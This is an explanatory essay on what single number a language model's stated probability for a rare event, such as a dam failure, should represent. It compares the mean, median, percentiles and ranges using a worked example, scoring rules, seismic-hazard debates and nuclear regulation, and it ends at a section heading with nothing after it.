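# What number a language model should report when asked for the probability of a rare event

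## What does a model's stated probability refer to, and why do rare events make it ambiguous?

A language model asked how likely a particular dam is to fail this year, or a laboratory leak is to start a pandemic, will usually give a single probability, such as 1 in 10,000. When the event is common, readers rarely disagree about what such a number means. When it is rare, the evidence is often so thin that the plausible probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and one number has to represent the whole range. Statisticians have several standard ways to reduce a range to one number, and for rare events the results can differ by a factor of a hundred.

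Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The prompt requested a "best estimate" and two bounds that the model was 90% confident contained the probability. The median best estimate was 10%. Asking for bounds only makes sense if a forecaster can be unsure about a probability, as one can be about a distance. But the prompt didn't specify whether the best estimate should be the average, the middle, or the most likely of the values the model considers possible.

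### The written number, the token probability and the internal signal

A model's stated probability is the number it writes in its answer. This number is text, like the rest of the model's output, and most users see only that output.

Researchers who want a measure that depends less on phrasing often use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can therefore ask "Will the dam fail this year, yes or no?" and read off the probability of "yes". This number is the probability of the next piece of text, and it may not match the chance of any event in the world, even when the prompt makes that chance clear. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence in which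 someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released that year, gave "red" a 99.7% probability of being the next word, though the chance of drawing a red marble was about 50%.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to factual questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

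A third approach is to examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A researcher can fit a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict some quantity from them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared all three measures on multiple-choice questions. Stated and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, probes on the activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. The researchers describe both kinds of confidence as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced part of how the model produces its stated confidence. The confidence signal gathers at the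 line break after the answer, then moves to the position where the model writes its confidence.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then choose between standing by the answer and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Each prediction was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the median gap between the two scores was 0.20 for numerical confidence, compared with 0.018 for token probabilities.

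These confidence experiments apply to rare events only by analogy, because they concern a model's confidence that its answer to a factual question is correct. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that confidence from the probability of a future event. A perfect system would answer every arithmetic problem with confidence 1, but no system could do that for a roll of a die. Still, the results are reason enough not to substitute one measure for another without checking. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) documents a similar mismatch outside question answering, between the choice probabilities a model states and those its actual choices imply.

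Whether a model has a degree of belief for any of these measures to capture is an open philosophical question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that such beliefs exist, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that, even if the beliefs exist, current techniques may fail to track them. The choice of summary does not have to wait for an answer. A user who receives "1 in 10,000" needs to know what the number means as a statement about the dam, and that depends on the evidence and on a convention for condensing it. The stated probability is therefore the main subject here. (A separate literature, including *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), estimates the tiny probability, down to 1 in a billion, that a model will itself produce some harmful output. That is a fact about the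 model's behaviour and has nothing to do with its forecasts.)

### Uncertainty about a chance

Suppose the inspection records for the dam leave two possibilities open. If the dam is sound, its chance of failing this year is 1 in a million, and if its foundation has a hidden flaw, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The forecaster gives 90% credence (degree of belief) to the sound dam and 10% to the flawed one. These credences over the possible values of the chance form a credal distribution, which will serve as the running example.

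An unknown chance is easiest to understand for events that repeat. According to an appendix from the National Academies Press, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov treated chance as the limit of a relative frequency, which is objective but which nobody can observe directly. But this dam goes through this year only once, so there is no long run of identical years to count.

One workable reading of the chance of a one-off event is the probability the forecaster would state after learning which of several open hypotheses is true. In the dam's case, the hypotheses concern a cause, the hidden flaw. They can also be rival models, since two engineering simulations of the same structure can give results that differ a hundredfold for its behavior in a flood. Or they can concern the reference class, the set of past cases that the new one belongs with. Large modern dams and old earthen dams have different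 failure records, and a large old dam could fairly be compared with either group. Risk analysts have long used a similar approach. Kaplan and Garrick's standard definition of risk separates the frequency of an accident from the analyst's probability for that frequency. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, restates this scheme in decision-theoretic terms, using a subjective probability to represent the analyst's uncertainty.

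On this reading, the spread depends on which hypotheses the forecaster treats as open. An engineer who knew everything about the concrete, the valves and the coming rainfall might be able to say whether the dam will fail, and at that level of detail the only possible chances are 0 and 1. Real forecasters use much less detailed hypotheses, and two forecasters with the same evidence could choose different levels of detail and so describe different credal distributions.

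### Spreads that are easy to confuse with it

Even someone certain that the chance is exactly 1 in 1,000 does not know whether the dam will fail. Dai and colleagues use the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, for randomness in the event itself, and epistemic uncertainty, for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. Their forecasting model separates the two by first drawing a chance from a distribution, then drawing a yes-or-no outcome with that chance. A credal distribution describes only the first step.

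Language models' estimates also vary because the models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a different number each time. Kauk ran every query five times and found that only about 54% of the variation in single-run estimates reflected stable differences between models and settings. The rest was scatter from run to run, and averaging five runs raised the stable share to 85%. This scatter reflects the sampling procedure. A model that writes "1 in 10,000" in all of a hundred runs could still either have evidence for exactly that chance or be averaging the two hypotheses of the running example each time.

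Researchers sometimes estimate a model's confidence from its repeated answers to the same question. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials gets a confidence of about 95%. This method doesn't work for the dam, because a model asked the yes-or-no question a hundred times would almost certainly answer no every time, and the estimate would be zero.

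A credal set is a set of probabilities, often an interval, that the forecaster considers admissible and does not weight. Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2015) illustrates it with an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the other 70 red or blue in unknown proportion. Some philosophers allow any single number from 0 to 0.7 as one's confidence that a ball drawn at random is blue. Others hold that the only rational response is the whole interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible number of blue balls instead has a credal distribution, with a mean of 0.35.

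Because a credal set has no weights, it has a lower and an upper bound but no mean or median, so the question of which of those two to report doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that withholding a number can reflect a clear judgement that the evidence would make any exact figure arbitrary. When a model writes "between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000", a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the range is a credal set or the two ends of a credal distribution.

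### How far apart the summaries fall

The mean of the running example is the credence-weighted average of the two chances:

$$0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001009$$

The mean is about 1 in 9,900. The hidden flaw contributes 99% of it, although it has only a tenth of the credence. The median and the mode are both 1 in a million. Forecasters who pool several people's estimates often use the geometric mean of odds, which averages on a logarithmic scale. At chances this small, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so this amounts to averaging the exponents: 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−3) = −5.7, and 10 to the power −5.7 is about 1 in 500,000.

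So "about 1 in a million" and "about 1 in 10,000" can both accurately report the same state of belief. A user who got these answers from two models might think the models had different beliefs about the dam, when they had only reported different summaries of the same belief.

The gap also appears when belief is spread over a continuous range of chances instead of two hypotheses. For example, a lognormal belief, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, might have a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm is then ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7 in 10,000, and about three quarters of the credence lies below it. The mode is the median multiplied by exp(−σ²), or about 1.4 in 100,000, so the mean is about nineteen times the mode. The mode also depends on the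 scale of the graph. Plotted against the logarithm of the chance, the same belief peaks at 1 in 10,000, so "the most likely value" can refer to either of two numbers that differ by a factor of about seven.

The mean is so far above the median because the interval is wide. If the 90% interval ran only from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 3,300, the mean would exceed the median by just a quarter.

The ambiguity mostly disappears for probabilities near 50%. In the last column below, the split is still 90/10, as in the running example, but the two possible chances are 45% and 65%.

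| Summary | Running example | Lognormal | Belief near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 9,900 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 47% |
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| Mode | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 47% |

The mean, median and mode also stay fairly close together for much vaguer beliefs, if those beliefs are centered near the middle of the scale. A Beta(3, 2) distribution, which Dai and colleagues use as an illustration, has a 90% interval from about 25% to 90%, but its mean is 60%, its median 61% and its mode 67%. They stay close because a chance cannot exceed 1. If the most likely value is 50%, no other value can be more than twice as large. If the most likely value is 1 in a million, other values can be thousands of times larger, and a small credence in one of those is enough to pull the mean well above the most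 likely value.

### Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened. Write *p* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

$$(p - y)^2$$

and the logarithmic score is

$$-y \ln p - (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

Lower is better for both scores. Unlike a count of right and wrong calls, they depend on how confident the forecast was. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both predict "yes", but if the answer is no, their Brier penalties are about 0.30 and 0.90. A low score alone does not prove that a model knows much about the individual questions, so the paper also compares models with a forecast that ignores what each question is about.

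A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. For a forecaster whose true probability is *q*, the expected Brier penalty for reporting *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest only when *p* = *q*. Absolute error, the distance between *p* and the outcome *y*, is not proper. A forecaster who thinks an event less likely than not minimises the expected penalty by reporting zero, and so would report zero for every rare event.

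Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. Likewise, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Checking this requires knowing the true value, which is easy to find for a river's length but impossible for the chance that a dam fails this year, because we can observe only whether the dam fails.

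## What is the case for reporting the mean?

A user who asks how likely the dam is to fail wants a probability of failure, not a judgment about which engineering hypothesis looks best. A forecaster's credal distribution over the dam's chance of failing already implies that probability, which is the mean of the distribution.

### From several chances to one probability

The argument has three premises. The forecaster's hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the credences in them add up to 1. On learning that a hypothesis is true, the forecaster would adopt its chance as their own probability for the event. And the forecaster's credences obey the ordinary rules of probability. One of those rules, the law of total probability, gives the probability of an event as a sum over the hypotheses:

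$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{failure} \mid H_i)$$

Each term is the credence in a hypothesis multiplied by the event's chance if that hypothesis is true, so the sum is the mean of the credal distribution. In the running example, the mean is 0.0001009, or about 1 in 9,900.

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Howard (1988) described uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", meaning the number one would assign as the probability if one knew it. This makes the step from chance to probability true by definition. Consistency then requires that the probability of a single occurrence be the mean of one's distribution over the definitive number. Howard explicitly rejected the median, which others had suggested.

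If a chance means a long-run frequency, a forecaster can use it as the probability of a single event only when they know of nothing relevant that sets that event apart. Kyburg (2013, from a 1987 workshop) considers the tenth toss of a die that may be loaded in *Higher Order Probabilities*. Knowing how often the die lands on two tells a forecaster how strongly to expect a two on that toss, provided it is an ordinary toss that nobody controls. Likewise, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for flawed dams is the right probability for this dam only if the forecaster knows of no distinguishing feature, such as a fresh crack.

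A sceptic can also ask what a credence in a hypothesis means. *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* (Marschak, 1974) contains letters on this question from 1966. Marschak, an economist, held that people's choices of bets reveal their probabilities, and that nobody can settle a bet on most scientific hypotheses, which are "urns sealed forever". The psychologist Ward Edwards replied that one can sometimes empty the urn and count the balls. Engineers could do the equivalent for the dam by drilling into its foundation. But a bet on which of two flood models is correct might never be settled. Most of Marschak's correspondents accepted that such probabilities are an "as if", a device for reaching probabilities of things people can observe. That is enough for the argument, because people can observe a dam failure.

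The averaging step first became well known as an objection to probabilities of probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) credited Max Woodbury with the argument that if an event's probability is itself uncertain, the event has a "composite" probability, the expectation of the uncertain one, so the extra layer accomplishes nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought the extra layer was essential for representing belief, partly because it describes how belief should change, but Kyburg reports that Skyrms's constraints include the same averaging rule. Both sides therefore agreed on the single probability that the distribution implies, even though they disagreed about whether the distribution is worth having.

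Another advantage of the mean is that it does not depend on how finely the forecaster divides the hypotheses. If the hypotheses were so detailed that every chance was 0 or 1, the forecaster in the running example would put credence 0.9998991 on a chance of 0 and 0.0001009 on a chance of 1. The median would drop from 1 in a million to 0, but the mean would stay at 0.0001009. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, relays a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a clever choice of hypotheses can produce any distribution one likes around the same probability for the event. Unlike a request for the mean, then, a request for a model's median chance is incomplete until someone specifies the hypotheses.

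### Bets, decisions and scores

A forecaster who states a number other than the mean can lose money whether or not the event happens. Suppose a forecaster with the credences of the running example states the median, 1 in a million, and trades at the prices their probabilities imply. A gambler pays the forecaster $1 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the dam fails. The gambler also sells the forecaster two $1 million tickets, one for $100 that pays if the dam fails and had the flaw, and one for 90 cents that pays if the dam fails and was sound. If the dam fails, the forecaster pays out $1 million on the gambler's ticket and collects $1 million on one of the other two. If it stands, no ticket pays. Either way the forecaster loses $99.90, the difference between the $100.90 they paid for tickets and the $1 they received. The sure loss disappears only if the gambler's ticket costs $100.90, which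 is the price the mean implies.

Kyburg describes such a forecaster as obliged to bet against themselves. The argument assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor, so Savage preferred to base probability on choices in general.

The same arithmetic applies to decisions. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion, and the operator can prevent any failure this year by keeping the reservoir low, at a cost of $20,000. With the reservoir full, the expected loss is $1,000 if the dam is sound and $1 million if it is flawed. Weighting these losses by the credences gives $100,900, which is the mean multiplied by $1 billion. This is more than $20,000, so the operator should lower the water. An operator who used 1 in a million would calculate an expected loss of $1,000 and leave the reservoir full.

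An analyst can also add means across hazards to get the expected total. Nuclear analysts customarily reported medians, and Lewis (1985) warned in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that they could not add those across accident sequences or reactors to get a total. For 1,000 dams like this one, the means sum to about 0.1 expected failures a year, while the medians sum to 0.001.

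Strictly proper scoring rules also favour reporting the mean, because they give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their actual probability, and the mean is the forecaster's probability that the dam fails. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster expects a penalty of about 0.0010 for reporting the mean of 1 in 9,900 and about 0.0014 for reporting 1 in a million.

None of this distinguishes the forecaster from someone who is certain that the chance is 1 in 9,900, because a spread of chances and its mean lead to the same bets on a single event. Pearl illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone forced to bet on the next toss would bet as though the coin were fair.

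### The least likely hypotheses set the number

For a rare event, most of the mean comes from hypotheses the forecaster thinks improbable. In the running example, cutting the sound dam's chance of failing from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion lowers the mean by less than 1%, while halving the credence in the flaw nearly halves the mean. Suppose the forecaster moves 1% of the credence from the sound dam to a third hypothesis, an advanced flaw that gives the dam a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The mean rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 900, although the forecaster still thinks the dam is probably sound. A model that analysed only the sound dam, however carefully, would account for only a small part of the mean.

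Published risk estimates can differ enough for this to matter. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews estimates of existential hazards, including the chance that risky influenza research starts a global pandemic. Two teams estimated that chance with the same simple model, multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it spreads, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Someone who gave the two answers equal credence would have a mean of about half the higher one, and changing the lower one by a factor of a thousand would barely affect that mean.

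### When the reasoning itself may be flawed

Every calculated risk comes with at least one alarming hypothesis, which is that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treated this as a case of the law of total probability. Let *f* be the chance that the argument about a catastrophe is flawed, *r* the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and *g* its chance if the argument is flawed. Then

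$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-f)\,r + f\,g$$

A safety report supplies only *r*. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The probability is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

A forecaster who accepts those inputs should report about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the safety report. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

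A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

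The chance of an error also grows with the length of an argument. An analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, could create a dangerous form of matter put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, which is more than a million times the estimate.

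The obvious complaint is that the last input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of its value in the collider case. The guess also matters enormously. Keeping the other two inputs of the worked example fixed gives:

| Chance of the event if the argument is flawed | Probability to report |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
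| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

But a forecaster who declines to guess still has to put some number there. Repeating the safety report's 1 in a billion amounts to choosing the last row, which assumes that a flaw in the argument would make no difference to the risk. That assumption may be true, but it needs a reason. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public bodies should treat catastrophic risks, makes a practical version of this reply. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

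A very low value is sometimes justified. A lottery's odds have a simple mechanism and a long record of draws behind them, so an error in somebody's calculation would hardly make a given ticket likely to win. A new physics experiment has less of a record, but even there a flaw in the safety argument need not mean danger. The accelerator had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety analysis had neglected a selection effect: observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound on the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

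Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the safety report's 1 in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million, the mean is still about 1 in 10 million. This reply works because the higher estimate dominates the average, so it won't reassure a critic who distrusts such averages. Better evidence would come from independent arguments that could each fail without the others failing. Their example is a later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, which argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones could not shed their electric charge, and that astronomical observations rule out the fast-growing kind even if both earlier arguments fail.

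The complaint about guessing is therefore a reason to doubt the mean's precision, but not a reason to think 1 in a billion is a better probability. Because the number alone can mislead, a model that answers "about 1 in a million" should add that nearly all of this probability comes from a guess about what happens if the safety argument is wrong. A reader with a better guess can then substitute it.

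### What the mean leaves out

The mean is sufficient for one event. For repeated exposures that share the same unknown chance, it isn't. Suppose 1,000 dams follow one design, and the possible flaw is in the design, so that either all of them have it or none do. Given the design's true chance, the dams fail independently of one another. The chance of at least one failure this year is

$$0.9\left[1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\right] + 0.1\left[1-(1-10^{-3})^{1000}\right] \approx 6.4\%$$

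A forecaster who treated the mean as the known chance would instead calculate

$$1-(1-0.0001009)^{1000} \approx 9.6\%$$

The expected number of failures is the same in both calculations, about 0.1. With a shared design, though, the failures cluster. In the 90% case there will almost certainly be none, and in the 10% case there may well be several. The chance of two or more failures is about 2.6%, compared with 0.5% if the mean were the known chance. So the shortcut overstates the risk of any failure at all and understates the risk of several by a factor of more than five. (If each dam had its own independent 10% chance of a flaw, 9.6% would be correct.)

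The more exposures there are, the more a forecaster needs to know beyond the mean. Howard showed that the probability of a given number of occurrences in *n* such trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of the chance, its square, its cube and so on up to the *n*th power. For two dams, the forecaster needs only the mean and the average of the square, which is the probability that both dams fail. In the running example, that probability is about 1 in 10 million, nearly ten times the square of the mean.

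The spread also determines how far new evidence should move the number. If one dam of the shared design fails, credence in the flaw rises from 10% to 99%, and the probability for the next dam rises from 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 1,000. If none of the 1,000 dams fails during the year, credence in the flaw falls to about 4% and the probability for each dam to about 1 in 25,000. A forecaster certain that the chance is 1 in 9,900 would keep that number in either case. Savage proved that past trials of this kind are irrelevant to future ones only for someone who puts all their credence on a single value of the chance.

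These updates depend on the assumption that every exposure carries the same chance of the event. Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave the example of American reactors, which had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. If all reactors share one unknown rate, this record gives a mean of 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% interval from 0.14 in 10,000 to 7.8 in 10,000. Apostolakis rejected the calculation because regulators and operators made major changes after the accident, so the reactors running today can't be assumed to have the same rate as those that ran before it.

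Two forecasts can have the same mean and call for different actions. Pearl discusses a patient whose chance of stomach cancer is 10%, judging from the clinic's usual cases. A doctor may be unwilling to act on that figure before asking questions, but may reasonably order an endoscopy if the probability is still 10% when no further question would change it much. For Pearl, confidence in a probability depends on how little it would change if one learned which of the open possibilities is true.

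The dam operator faces a similar choice, and here it has a price. Lowering the reservoir costs $20,000. If a survey could reveal the flaw first, the operator would lower the water only when the dam was flawed, and the expected cost would fall to

$$0.9 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.1 \times \$20{,}000 = \$2{,}900$$

The survey is worth up to $17,100, but it would be worth nothing to an operator certain that the chance is 1 in 9,900. An operator given only that number therefore can't tell that a survey would be worth paying for. Abramson (1990), a statistician at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected to regulators' reliance on the mean on similar grounds, arguing that replacing the distribution with one number can rule out some of a decision-maker's options.

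How often this matters in practice is disputed. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues, against official guidance on risk assessment, that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value for the decision at hand. The dam example supports that claim for some costs of lowering the reservoir. If lowering it cost less than $1,000, the operator should do it even if the dam is sound, and if it cost more than $1 million, the operator should not do it even if the dam is flawed. In both cases the survey would not change the decision, and the operator would need only the mean. Between those two costs, the right decision depends on whether the dam is sound or flawed.

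## What is the case for a median, a geometric mean or a range?

The forecaster often knows least about the hypotheses that contribute most to the mean. In the running example, the forecaster gives the hidden flaw a 10% credence, which may be little better than a guess. If that credence were 1%, the mean would be about 1 in 91,000, and if it were 20%, about 1 in 5,000. People who prefer a median, a geometric mean or a range mostly want a summary that depends less on such guesses.

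### The median

The median is 1 in a million at all three of those credences, and it stays there until the credence in the flaw reaches one half. Giving an alarming theory about dams a few percent credence can raise a forecaster's mean many times over, but moving the median takes a far stronger case. The median is also probably the dam's true chance. If an examiner penalises a forecaster by the distance between the stated chance and the true one, reporting the median minimises the expected penalty, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.

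But dam operators pay for failures, and 99% of the expected loss comes from the hypothesis that the median doesn't reflect. For the same reason, an insurer that set its premiums by the median would collect far too little to cover its claims.

The median can also be unstable. Raising the credence in the flaw from 49% to 51% moves the median from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, while the mean rises by only 4%. The median is most useful when reported with the mean. If two models report similar medians but very different means, their estimates probably match for the ordinary case and differ for an improbable one, which the user can then ask about.

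### The dispute over mean hazard in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have argued about this choice in print for two decades. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Because seismologists disagree about where earthquakes start and how shaking fades with distance, analysts build a logic tree, in which each fork is a modelling question and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Each complete path through the tree gives one estimate of the yearly probability, and the weighted average of these estimates is called the mean hazard.

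In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in *Earthquake Spectra* against relying on the mean of the branch estimates. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes their alternative as a percentile of those estimates, usually the 85th or 90th. Choosing a percentile makes the degree of caution explicit, whereas with the mean it depends on how far the branches disagree. For a lognormal belief, the mean falls at about the 76th percentile if the 90% interval spans a factor of 100, and at about the 92nd if it spans a factor of 10,000. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which plot a US seismic hazard model, include a warning that outlier branches can dominate the mean, and one map shows the percentile at which the mean falls in each area.

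A further objection concerns the weights, because the law of total probability applies only if the branches exclude one another and cover every possibility. *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) explains why both conditions are hard to meet in practice. Adding branches makes the tree more complete, but it also makes it more likely that two of them are really the same model counted twice.

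McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, replied that if a decision-maker needs a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, also argued for the mean over percentiles, which are also called fractiles. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, later answered the objection about weights, arguing that it holds only if a weight is the probability that a model is true. Musson holds that no model is true, and reads the weight instead as the probability that the model is the one analysts should use.

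That reading doesn't remove the double-counting, but percentiles have the same problem because they come from the same weights. They can also be more sensitive to those weights than the mean is. In the running example, the 85th percentile is 1 in a million and the 95th is 1 in 1,000. If the credence in the flaw rose from 10% to 16%, the 85th percentile would rise a thousandfold, while the mean would rise by about 60%. Percentiles also depend on how detailed the model is. A model that scatters earthquakes at random over a region and one that describes individual, poorly known faults can have the same mean hazard but very different percentiles.

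Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, trace the dispute to two ways of reading the tree, which they illustrate with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random before every toss, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.54, which is the mean. If the same unknown boy instead tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, not 0.54. A seismic site resembles the single unknown coin, so Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard, and that there is no more reason to represent the distribution by its mean than by its median or mode.

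They are right about the frequency, but the conclusion about the mean doesn't follow. Someone betting on the next toss of the unknown coin should still treat heads as 54% likely. The distribution describes what is known about the frequency, and its mean is the probability of the next event.

The difference matters when someone tests a forecast, and on this point Marzocchi and colleagues have the stronger argument. They warn that testing only the mean can lead to the rejection of reliable models. For example, 1,000 dams might either all share the hidden flaw or all lack it. The mean implies about ten failures among them in a century. If none fails, a tester who treated the mean as the known rate would reject the forecast, because at that rate the chance of no failures is less than 1 in 20,000. But the forecaster thought it 90% likely that the dams were sound, and 1,000 sound dams would have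 about a 90% chance of no failures.

Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, suggested that it may be more rational to fix the probability and average the strength of shaking than to average the probabilities. Suppose two equally credible models estimate the level of shaking that a site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each year. One gives 0.2 g and the other 0.6 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), and in both models doubling the level cuts the probability of exceeding it to an eighth. The average level is 0.4 g, but the average probability of exceeding 0.4 g is 1.75 in 10,000. The engineer has to design for about 0.48 g to bring that down to 1 in 10,000. Averaging the shaking may suit a design code, but it doesn't give the probability that the shaking will exceed the design level.

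In practice the mean has won. Zanetti quotes a 2021 textbook that calls it "the nearly universal choice" for summarizing such analyses.

### What US nuclear regulation prescribes

Before 1975, the American nuclear regulator had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that officials instead used deliberately pessimistic assumptions to put an upper bound on the consequences. The Commission adopted numerical safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. One of them is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. The Commission chose mean estimates for comparing plants with these goals, and it also asked analysts to quantify the important uncertainties.

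Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the policy statement "was not a regulation" but had influenced regulatory actions, chiefly the guidelines for analysing proposed rules.

NRC guidance on earthquakes has used both medians and means. An earlier guide compared each new site with a reference probability. The staff calculated it by taking the median probability, at each of 29 sites, that shaking would exceed the plant's design level, and then taking the median of those 29 values. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), a voluntary guide, offers an alternative based on means. Its target is a mean annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that safety-related structures begin to deform permanently. The industry has also adopted means. NEI (2026), a white paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, defines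 an earthquake cutoff for emergency planning as a mean frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year.

A limit of 1 in 100,000 is stricter when it applies to the mean than when it applies to the median. A site whose median just meets the limit could easily have a mean two or three times as high, and would then fail if the limit applied to the mean. A company that sets a risk threshold for a language model's forecasts also has to specify whether the threshold applies to the mean or the median.

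Regulators who want extra caution can give more weight to severe losses without changing the probability. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed counting early deaths slightly more heavily when a single accident caused many of them. Other people can then see and dispute the preference for avoiding catastrophes, whereas reporting an 85th percentile mixes that preference into the probability estimate.

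### Pooling several forecasters and summarising one

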